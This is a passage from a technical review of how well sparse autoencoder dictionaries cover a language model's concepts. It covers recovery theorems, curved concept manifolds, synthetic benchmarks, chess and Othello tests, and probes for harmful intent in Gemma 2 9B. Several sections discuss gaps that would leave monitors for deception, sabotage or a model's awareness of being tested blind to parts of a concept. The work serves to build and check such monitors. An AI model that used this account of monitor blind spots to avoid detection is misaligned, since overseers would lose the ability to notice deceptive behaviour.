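$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. Recovering a concept means that one entry has nearly the same direction and, above some threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs.

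The proof works by elimination. Suppose $K=3$, and deception occurs in some inputs with money and email, and in others with health and phone calls. If the dictionary reconstructs both kinds of input well, three of its entries must span the directions for deception, money and email, and three must span those for deception, health and phone calls. The two groups share exactly one entry, which must represent deception. If deception never occurred without money, every such group would share two entries, and the argument could not separate the two concepts. The theorem therefore requires that whenever one concept is active, any other is absent with at least a fixed probability $\rho$.

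How many concepts the theorem covers depends on how quickly prevalence falls. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-s}$ with $s>1$, the guarantee covers a number of concepts proportional to $m^{1-1/s}$. For $s=2$, the tail mass is proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \le \sqrt{m/C}.$$

The proof requires $C > 1$, so for a dictionary of 131,072 entries the guarantee covers at most the 362 most common concepts. Covering twice as many requires a dictionary four times as wide. When $s=1$, which roughly describes word frequencies, the guarantee covers no concepts. With 10 million concepts, for example, the tail mass for the same dictionary would be more than four times the prevalence of the most common concept.

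These are worst-case figures. In simulations with known concepts, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered many more of them than the theorem guarantees. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the order in which concepts get dictionary entries, with common ones first, than how many get one.

### General concepts and their special cases

Nested concepts violate the condition about absence, because a false invoice never occurs without deception. Peng and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for families of one parent and two children, where the parent always appears with exactly one child. Each family needs three entries, so the tail mass now covers the families beyond the first $m/3$. If the parent's prevalence exceeds a constant times that mass, the dictionary has one entry that fires on nearly the same inputs the parent appears in, and another for each child.

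This seems to contradict the proof that training favours absorption, but the two proofs make different assumptions about how strongly concepts are present. If the parent has strength $z_p$, the child has strength $z_c$ and the degree of absorption is $\delta$, the parent entry must fire with strength

$$z_p - \delta z_c ,$$

which can't be negative. In the basic toy model of Chanin and colleagues, both strengths were always 1, so $\delta$ could rise all the way to 1. Peng and colleagues assume that every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 occurs, including a faint parent with a strong child. Any absorption would then cause errors on some inputs. Their dictionary also gains nothing by firing fewer than $K$ entries, whereas a sparsity penalty rewards it for doing so. Nobody has measured which assumptions better describe deception and its sub-cases.

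### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, mostly for search. They trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million texts, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They set $k$, the number of entries allowed to fire, to 32 at the four smallest widths, 64 at the next three and 128 at the two largest.

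If dictionaries recover common concepts first, an entry for a common concept should reappear in every larger dictionary. When entries were matched by direction, 73% of those in the 4,096-entry dictionaries for the Google model reappeared in every larger dictionary, as did 69% for Nvidia's. When entries were matched by which texts made them fire, the figures were 60% and 66%. Common entries were more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 entries, a randomly chosen persistent entry was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

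Two dictionaries trained on different text should also share the entries for concepts that appear often in both sets of text. The researchers found an overlap of 26–59% between their dictionaries, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that the shared entries are basic concepts. An entry that combines two concepts could also recur if the combination is common everywhere. The third test comes closer to measuring coverage because it uses labelled concepts that form hierarchies. Peng and colleagues looked for entries for the first letter and first two letters of words, the continent and country of cities, and the biological groups of species, from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the best entry and threshold on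 half of the data and computed the F1 score on the other half. The average F1 at every level of each hierarchy was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072, and the dictionaries increasingly had separate entries for a parent and its child.

No dictionary of any width could reliably detect a city's continent from the name alone. Detection worked only when the researchers put the name into a question, such as "what continent is Lyon in".

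### Why a parent entry disappears and returns

In some hierarchies, the best entry for the parent got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting, because it happens at intermediate widths. For words that start with "a", the best entry in each of three dictionaries for the Google model had the following recall on four groups of words:

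| Width | $k$ | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate entries had replaced the general entry for most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Someone who compared only the two narrower dictionaries would have concluded that widening destroys the general entry.

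Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a "molecular model", in which an entry's direction can combine several basic concepts as a molecule combines atoms. Suppose a language model has directions for pets, cats and dogs, and every text about a pet is about either a cat or a dog. The directions the dictionary learns depend on how many entries it can use for these three concepts.

| Entries for the family | What their directions represent | Entries that fire on a cat | Is there an entry for all pets? |
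|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly pet, with some cat and some dog | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | No |
| 3 | Pet; cat; dog | 2 | Yes |

To reach the last row, a dictionary must have a third entry and be able to fire two entries at once. If the sparsity setting is too tight to allow this, the dictionary will stay in the middle row however wide it becomes. The third entry must also reduce the error, which it does only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, as the theorem assumes. When the two are always equally strong, two combined entries already rebuild every activation perfectly.

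Sparsity seems to explain much of the dip for letters. In the table, $k$ quadruples between the second and third rows, so the return of the general entry can't be attributed to width alone. When Peng and colleagues set $k$ to 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. But loosening the sparsity also reduced the share of persistent entries in the 4,096-entry dictionary for the Google model from 73% to 59%.

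The entries' directions also fit the molecular model. The median cosine similarity among the best entries for one- and two-letter prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072. This drop is expected if the wider dictionary no longer mixes the shared "a" direction into every entry.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened in the Claude dictionaries, where one entry for San Francisco became eleven with similar directions. On this view, the sparsity penalty was too strong, and a weaker one would bring back a general entry for the city. Nobody has reported retraining those dictionaries to test this.

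### The conflict with the absorption results

Chanin and colleagues also varied width and sparsity and used first letters, but they reached different conclusions from Peng and colleagues. They studied activations for single tokens in Gemma 2 2B, which generates text, at widths up to about 65,000. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, and each text in the letter test was a single word. An activation inside a text-generating model may have to carry many more concepts at once, including whatever the model needs to predict the next word. If so, an L0 that is more than enough for an embedding could be too low for Gemma.

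But tight sparsity can't be the whole explanation. Under the molecular model, loosening the sparsity should bring back clean parent entries. Chanin and colleagues instead found that the best entries for letters had the highest average F1 at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma and 50–100 in the second half. Above those levels, the entries fired on too many inputs.

The two groups also used different metrics. Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate, whereas Peng and colleagues averaged F1 scores, and that average can improve while some holes remain. Even at the largest width, Peng and colleagues' entry for "a" missed about 7% of words beginning with "ap", and they did not check whether other entries had absorbed those words. A direct comparison would measure the absorption rate in Gemma dictionaries of 131,072 entries or more at several values of $k$. Peng and colleagues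 call activations inside language models the natural next test.

### Curved concepts and competition for entries

In the theory of Peng and colleagues, every concept has a single direction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask what happens when some concepts instead form curved sets, called manifolds. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

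They treat training as a decision about how to divide $N$ entries among the concepts. If concept $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ entries, the dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on concept $i$, including the sparsity penalty. For a concept that is simply present or absent, one entry does the whole job and a second adds nothing. If all concepts are like this, the best dictionary has one entry for each of the $N$ most common. When frequencies fall as $i^{-1}$, the rarest concept it includes has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which agrees with the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found in the Claude dictionaries.

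For a curved concept, each additional entry can cover a smaller piece of the curve and reduce the loss a little further. The next entry on a very common curve may then be worth more than the first entry for a rare concept. Suppose that frequencies fall as $i^{-s}$ and the loss on every concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The number of concepts with at least one entry then grows as

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \beta > s-1,\\ N^{(1+\beta)/s} & \text{if } \beta < s-1.\end{cases}$$

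With $s=1.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many entries recovers only about five times as many concepts. A single curved concept can take up most of a dictionary. In a numerical simulation where only the most common concept was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries recovered 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million entries all went to the curve.

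Whether this runaway growth happens depends on the shape of the curved set. Michaud and colleagues measured loss curves for SAEs trained on artificial data. On a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of entries. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 entries, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. But when they let the points' distance from the centre vary by a factor of up to four, the loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, because the strength of a concept usually varies between inputs, and they regard it as the best argument against runaway growth.

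Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of crowding in Gemma Scope. Entries that divide a low-dimensional curve very finely should have almost identical directions, but they found few entries like this. Several dictionaries had between 10 and 100 entries with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. They leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem.

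The value of $s$ is also uncertain. They estimate it at about 1.5 to 1.7 from how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. But the slopes they measured were −0.74 and −0.57, and by their formula the slope should equal $-s$, which would put $s$ below 1. If so, crowding could not occur and the recovery principle would guarantee nothing. The frequencies of entries may also differ from those of concepts, so neither estimate is reliable. If $s$ is well above 1, a steeper fall has opposite effects in the two theories. It shrinks the tail mass and strengthens the guarantee of recovery, but it also increases the benefit of using entries on common curved concepts.

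### Curved concepts in real dictionaries

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how trained dictionaries handle curved concepts. They found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, activations for ages, temperatures, colours, years and days of the week lie along smooth, low-dimensional shapes. Moving an activation along one of these shapes gradually changed the model's output, so the model appears to use the shapes.

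A dictionary can represent such a shape in three ways. In *capture*, a few entries span the whole shape and fire together everywhere on it. In *shattering*, each entry fires on its own region of the shape. In *dilution*, many partly redundant entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, capture was best when about four entries could fire at once. Dictionaries shattered the shapes when fewer could fire and diluted them when many more could.

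Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on Llama, including TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. Averaged over shapes and designs, reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of entries needed to span a shape, which indicates dilution. Most dictionaries represented calendar years with some entries for the final digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade. Different entries covered different days of the week.

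Dividing up a shape doesn't necessarily leave its parts uncovered, because an entry for a single day may still be clean. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that curved shapes can arise from ordinary concepts that tend to be active together. The activations of twelve month-related entries from their largest dictionary reproduced the circular arrangement of dates, and those of eight colour entries reproduced a curved arrangement of colours. They chose these entries by inspection, so the examples show only that curved shapes can arise this way.

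The two accounts differ more over whether greater width will eventually help. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries across all 68 layers of two models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how much a wider dictionary reduced the reconstruction error. In a separate experiment on 150 synthetic shapes, those with more dimensions benefited less from extra width, and more curved ones had more error remaining at the largest width. This suggests that some layers contain structure that even very wide dictionaries reconstruct poorly. But reconstruction error doesn't measure how many concepts a dictionary recovers, and a dictionary could have a good entry for sabotage in a layer that it reconstructs poorly.

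Both theories also describe dictionaries that come close to minimising their loss, but trained SAEs may not do so. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic nested concepts while varying the sparsity penalty, the width and the degree of nesting. None recovered all the concepts, and none merged them as an optimal solution is known to do in the two-concept case. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were typically far from the true ones, and about ten times as many entries fired as should have. The recovery principle doesn't apply to such dictionaries, because they exceed its limit of $K$ active entries. A TopK design enforces a limit directly, which may be why the simulations of Peng and colleagues turned out better.

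### Which safety concepts might go missing

If Peng and colleagues are right, the missing concepts are mostly rare ones, along with general ones that a tight sparsity setting has merged into their special cases. A team whose dictionary has entries for fraud and hacking but none for harmful requests should be able to recover the general entry by raising $k$ and, if necessary, the width. If common curved concepts use up entries, widening the dictionary would add rare concepts much more slowly than their frequency suggests. A common concept that is itself curved could also have no single entry that represents it.

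Safety concepts may violate the assumption about co-occurrence. In ordinary text, a character who deceives someone nearly always has a motive, and a description of a test nearly always comes with questions or instructions. When one concept rarely occurs without another, $\rho$ is small, and the constant $C$ in the proof grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. If one concept occurs without the other only 1% of the time, the same guarantee requires about ten times the prevalence needed at 10%. Training text in which one concept occurs without the other, such as accidental falsehoods or lies without an obvious motive, would help more than additional typical cases.

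It is still unclear whether safety concepts are linear. Bhalla and colleagues recovered curved arrangements for political bias and for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. A model's suspicion that it is being tested might also come in degrees. If growing suspicion only increases the activation along one direction, a single entry can represent it. If the direction also changes as suspicion grows, the dictionary may have one entry for vague doubt and another for near certainty, and a monitor that uses only one of them would miss the rest of the range. To find groups of entries that represent one concept together, Bhalla and colleagues looked for entries that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would explain. This separated the known shapes much better than comparing the entries' directions.

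The theorem depends on a concept's prevalence in the dictionary's own training text, which researchers can change. For example, if a concept is active in one input per million, replacing 1% of the text with material in which it is active in one input per hundred raises its prevalence about a hundredfold. The new material may also introduce other new concepts and increase the tail mass, so the improvement relative to the threshold could be smaller.

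Prevalence also counts only inputs in which the model represents the concept, not all those where a person would say it applies. In the continent test, for example, Lyon is always in Europe, but the dictionaries could detect this only when the text included a question about it. Likewise, transcripts of safety tests might do little to produce an entry for "I am being tested" if the model seldom represents that concept while processing them.

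## Tests on systems whose true features are known

The theories of Peng and colleagues and of Michaud and colleagues predict which concepts a dictionary should recover, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts to check these predictions against. Researchers can get closer to one by studying a model of a small world with exact rules, such as a board game, where a program can work out every fact about the current position. These labels are exact, but researchers still need a probe to show that the model represents each fact. Researchers can also generate artificial activations from directions they chose themselves. They then know every feature and every input in which it is active, so they know the denominator of the coverage fraction.

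### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small GPT models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The game transcripts listed only the moves, so the models had to infer where the pieces stood. The researchers' main list of concepts had one item for each type of piece on each square, or 768 for chess and 128 for Othello.

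Their coverage score takes the best F1 that any single entry achieves for each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$, and averages these over the list:

$$\text{coverage score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ counts entry $i$ as firing when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and $t$ ranges from 0 to 0.9.

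A second score, board reconstruction, measures how much of the position a person could read off from all the entries together. On 1,000 games, the researchers found the set $H_g$ of entries that indicate property $g$ with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that $g$ was true whenever any entry in $H_g$ fired. If $\hat{b}(\mathbf{x})$ is the predicted board and $b(\mathbf{x})$ the real one, the score is the average over the test positions $\mathcal{D}$, at the best threshold:

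$$\text{reconstruction score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{D}} F_1\big(\hat{b}(\mathbf{x});\,b(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

The best results for the positions of pieces were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
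| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper's appendix gives lower scores for chess, 0.41 and 0.67. The probes show that the models represent nearly every item on the list, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.98 reflects a real lack of coverage. A dictionary would score about 0.48 if it divided every item evenly among three entries. Reconstruction is much better because many entries fire on combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such an entry reliably indicates both pieces when it fires, but it doesn't fire in most positions that contain only one of them.

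Karvonen and colleagues also scored strategic properties of chess positions. These vary much more:

| Property | Linear probe | Best entry | Best entry, random-weights model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
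| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The entry for having a queen looks almost perfect, but the last column shows that an SAE on an untrained model does nearly as well. Players usually keep their queens until late in the game, so the move number is a good clue to whether a player still has one. If a property is true in a share $p$ of positions, an entry that fired on every position would get an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.52 when $p$ is 35%.

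The clearest gap in coverage is the ability to give check. A probe detects it well, but the best dictionary entry barely beats the random-weights baseline. Forks and pins are weaker evidence of a gap. Their low probe scores suggest that the model does not represent them linearly, so they may not belong among the concepts counted when calculating coverage.

The same study shows how easily a clue can inflate a score. Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces still on their starting squares. With those pieces included, the reconstruction score of an SAE on the model's first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board. Scores on a list of safety concepts could be inflated in the same way if, say, every deceptive transcript was longer than every honest one.

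### Artificial activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on synthetic data built from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each input. Most designs recovered 7–9% of the features. The researchers gave every SAE the right width and L0, so neither setting can explain the failure. In a version of the data where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same version.

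In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. This version produced the 7–9% figure. TopK did better, at 43%, but almost all the features that each design recovered were common ones, because rare features contribute so little to the average error.

SynthSAEBench, from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is larger and has more structure, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and never at the same time as a sibling. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 entries, so even a perfect one could cover only a quarter of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because, they argue, dictionaries for real models are also narrower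 than the number of true features.

Each entry's F1 measures how well it detects the true feature with the most similar direction. The highest average F1 across entries was about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but had poor F1 scores, so ranking designs by reconstruction would have put a worse dictionary first. As in real models, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Because the 0.88 is an average over dictionary entries, it leaves out the true features that no entry matched.

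Knowing the true features also lets researchers check the evaluation measures themselves. Chanin used versions of the SAEBench measures to score 35 SAEs trained on this data. Probes that could use 16 entries detected common features with more than 99% accuracy in almost every SAE, but the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probes can therefore be highly accurate even when the entries are quite inaccurate. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the test of spurious correlation removal, one of the two tests he advises against.

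### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

No such answer key exists for a language model, but researchers can check whether a trained dictionary beats one that learned less. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions. One keeps its random starting directions throughout training. Another may adjust each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start. The third keeps its random encoder, so training can change only the thresholds at which entries fire and the directions they add. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

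| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single entry as a probe | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing a few entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Automatic labels for the version with nearly random directions were almost as accurate as those for the trained version (0.88 versus 0.90).

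*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* somewhat overstates its results when it concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on everything. The best baseline result for probing comes from one version and the best for editing from another. In 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

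The handicaps are also milder than they sound. Two of the three versions have a fully trained encoder, which decides when an entry fires, so their entries can learn to detect a concept even if the direction they add is random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still move far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Freezing the encoder is the harshest test of detection, and in that version only about 30% of entries had labels that scored above 0.7.

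Guessing gets 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the dictionary with frozen directions still achieves almost nine tenths of the trained dictionary's improvement over chance. This is a problem for coverage estimates, because a survey of safety concepts that used an accuracy of 0.7 as its threshold would count many concepts as covered when the dictionary has no clean entry for them.

### When too few entries can fire

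Artificial data can also show why dictionaries miss features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from the true number of active features. They used five features, with two active on average, and made the first more likely to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started an SAE from the correct dictionary but lowered its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the entries for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction.

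This happens because a dictionary with too few active entries has to leave something out. An entry that is already active can reduce the error by including a small component of the features that usually occur with its own. When the researchers made the first feature tend not to occur with the others, the entries included a negative component of it instead. They illustrate this with an entry for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

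In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, the researchers set the L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true directions. The researchers also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so better optimisation wouldn't help. SAE designs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which here would rank the correct dictionary below the trained one.

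Setting the L0 too low damaged every dictionary entry. Setting it too high also mixed features, but many entries stayed correct. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the damage.

In a real model nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine similarity between entries' directions, because entries that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the toy data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes did best at around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their entries may be mixtures of features.

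That conclusion seems to conflict with the first-letter experiments, where the best single entries for letters came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25–100. The probes may explain part of the difference, since on one Gemma layer they could combine 16 entries, and a group of entries can work well even if none of them is clean. The right L0 may also differ between entries, as some of Gemma's entries seemed to become cleaner at an L0 of 750 while others became more mixed.

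### When the dictionary is too narrow

A shortage of entries has a similar effect, which *Feature Hedging* demonstrates with a dictionary of a single entry and two features at right angles. The parent feature $\mathbf{a}$ occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with its child $\mathbf{c}$ in another 10%. Suppose the entry uses the direction $\mathbf{a}\cos\theta+\mathbf{c}\sin\theta$ both to detect and to rebuild. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent is alone and $1-\sin 2\theta$ when both are present, so on average it is

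$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A clean entry for the parent has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees and the entry contains about 0.3 units of the child for every unit of the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the child's component, because the entry fires no more often with that component than without it.

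In this example the entry still fires exactly when the parent is present, so its F1 is perfect and only steering would reveal the mixture. Detection gets worse when the other feature can also occur alone, because the entry then responds weakly to it. Detection also gets worse when two features tend to exclude each other. For example, if lies were rare in technical writing, an entry for lying might contain a negative component of technical language and fire too weakly on a false test report.

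Hedging, unlike absorption, comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow dictionaries. To measure it in real models, the researchers added 64 entries to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old entries' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 entries or fewer but still above zero at 65,536.

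The researchers tried giving the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss because those dictionaries are narrow. When they weighted each level at about three quarters of the next larger one, the SAE did better on k-sparse probing than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and its absorption score remained good. They do not expect any single weighting to remove both problems for every feature.

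### How far the results carry over

Real activations may look nothing like the artificial ones used in these tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that its features occur independently, but argues that a more realistic test would only be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider most earlier work of this kind too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. The features in their own benchmark are correlated and nested, yet a typical entry in its best dictionaries matches a true feature well. This gives some reason to doubt that realism only makes the test harder.

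One likely reason is crowding. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's most similar neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce roughly the same value in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 0.36. The 7–9% figure therefore comes from unusually crowded data, so it is not a good estimate for a language model. SynthSAEBench is unrealistically easy in a different way, however, because its rarest features occur about once in 2,000 inputs, far more often than many safety concepts would.

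Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend synthetic data as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work in a model where some are not. They add that their benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, including the advantage of probes over dictionary entries. This is a good argument for taking failures seriously, but it gives no reason to trust successes. For example, TopK SAEs recovered features almost perfectly on synthetic data, but on Gemma, TopK SAEs with frozen parts remained competitive with fully trained ones. The researchers attribute the earlier success to the simplified data. Results can also depend on the design of the synthetic model. When Chanin varied it, the correlation between the spurious-correlation score and the true quality of the dictionaries ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

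The board-game results avoid this objection because the activations come from trained networks, but they test a different kind of concept from deception. A program can compute from the list of moves whether a knight stands on f3. The knight's position also affects which moves are legal, so tracking it is useful to a chess model in every game. Deception depends on the model's knowledge and the belief it is trying to create in the user, and no program can compute those from a transcript.

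## Supervised probes as a check on dictionary entries

No program can compute labels for deception or harmful intent, but people can label examples, and a linear probe trained on those examples can be used to check a dictionary. If the probe finds a concept in a layer's activations and no dictionary entry matches it, either the dictionary is missing the concept or the probe has combined several other concepts that the model represents separately. Most studies comparing probes with dictionaries test which is the better detector, so their results have to be reinterpreted before they can be used to assess coverage.

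It helps to compare four probes, each more restricted than the one above it.

| What the probe reads | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| The full activation | A linear readout can find the concept at this layer |
| The dictionary's reconstruction | The entries together preserve the information |
| A few entries | A small group of entries represents the concept |
| One entry | The dictionary may have a clean entry |

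The score usually falls on the way down, and where it falls indicates what went wrong. A probe on the reconstruction is really a probe on all the entries at once, because a probe with direction $\mathbf{w}$ computes

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i),$$

which gives entry $i$ the weight $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. If this probe does well and a probe on a few entries does badly, the concept is spread widely over the dictionary. If even the reconstruction does badly, the dictionary has probably lost something.

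### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues ran all four kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. They expected probes built from a few entries to generalize better to unfamiliar data, because a probe on the full activation can more easily learn accidental patterns in its training set.

The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A second set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply, and the second set used jailbreaks that were absent from training. A harmful request kept its label whether or not the model would have complied.

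The probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Single entries did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes on roughly five to twenty entries came close to the full probe on familiar data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The probe on the reconstruction lost 0.0018 AUROC on familiar data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so the drop on unfamiliar data, from 0.999 to about 0.951, means the probe ranks about 5% of such pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.1%. The small loss on familiar data shows that much of the information survives in the reconstruction, but training a probe on it is less likely to produce a direction that also works on other data.

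The researchers suspected that the dictionaries lacked entries specific to chat. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but never on the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the full probe, and in some cases the best single entry came close to the full probe. But the loss on unfamiliar reconstructions fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Dictionaries trained on chat data from scratch did about as well as the fine-tuned ones.

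Half of the gap closed even though the model stayed the same, so the model's lack of a unified concept cannot explain that half, unless the improved entries are themselves composites. The researchers also tried adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeated various numbers of times, and resetting a share of the entries so they could learn something new. Neither attempt made a clear difference. Repeating the prompts should have helped if rarity were the only obstacle, although the researchers warn that noise between training runs may have hidden an effect.

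The comparison slightly favors the full probe. One of the entries that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues from the data before the final comparison. A probe on the full activation would presumably have learned these clues too, without anyone noticing.

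### Why the entries fell short

Smith and colleagues suspect that several causes operate together. The model may have no unified concept of harmful intent. The concept may also depend on the values of whoever wrote the labels, though it is then surprising that a linear probe transfers so well. The dictionary may have learned the component concepts imprecisely or may lack some of them, so that a sparse probe has to approximate the missing directions with the available entries. Finally, entries may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the relevant ones.

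These explanations have different consequences for coverage. Missing components are gaps in the dictionary, while imprecise components are entries that miss some instances of the concept. If the probe relies on accidental patterns, the fault is in the probe, and the result is little evidence about the dictionary.

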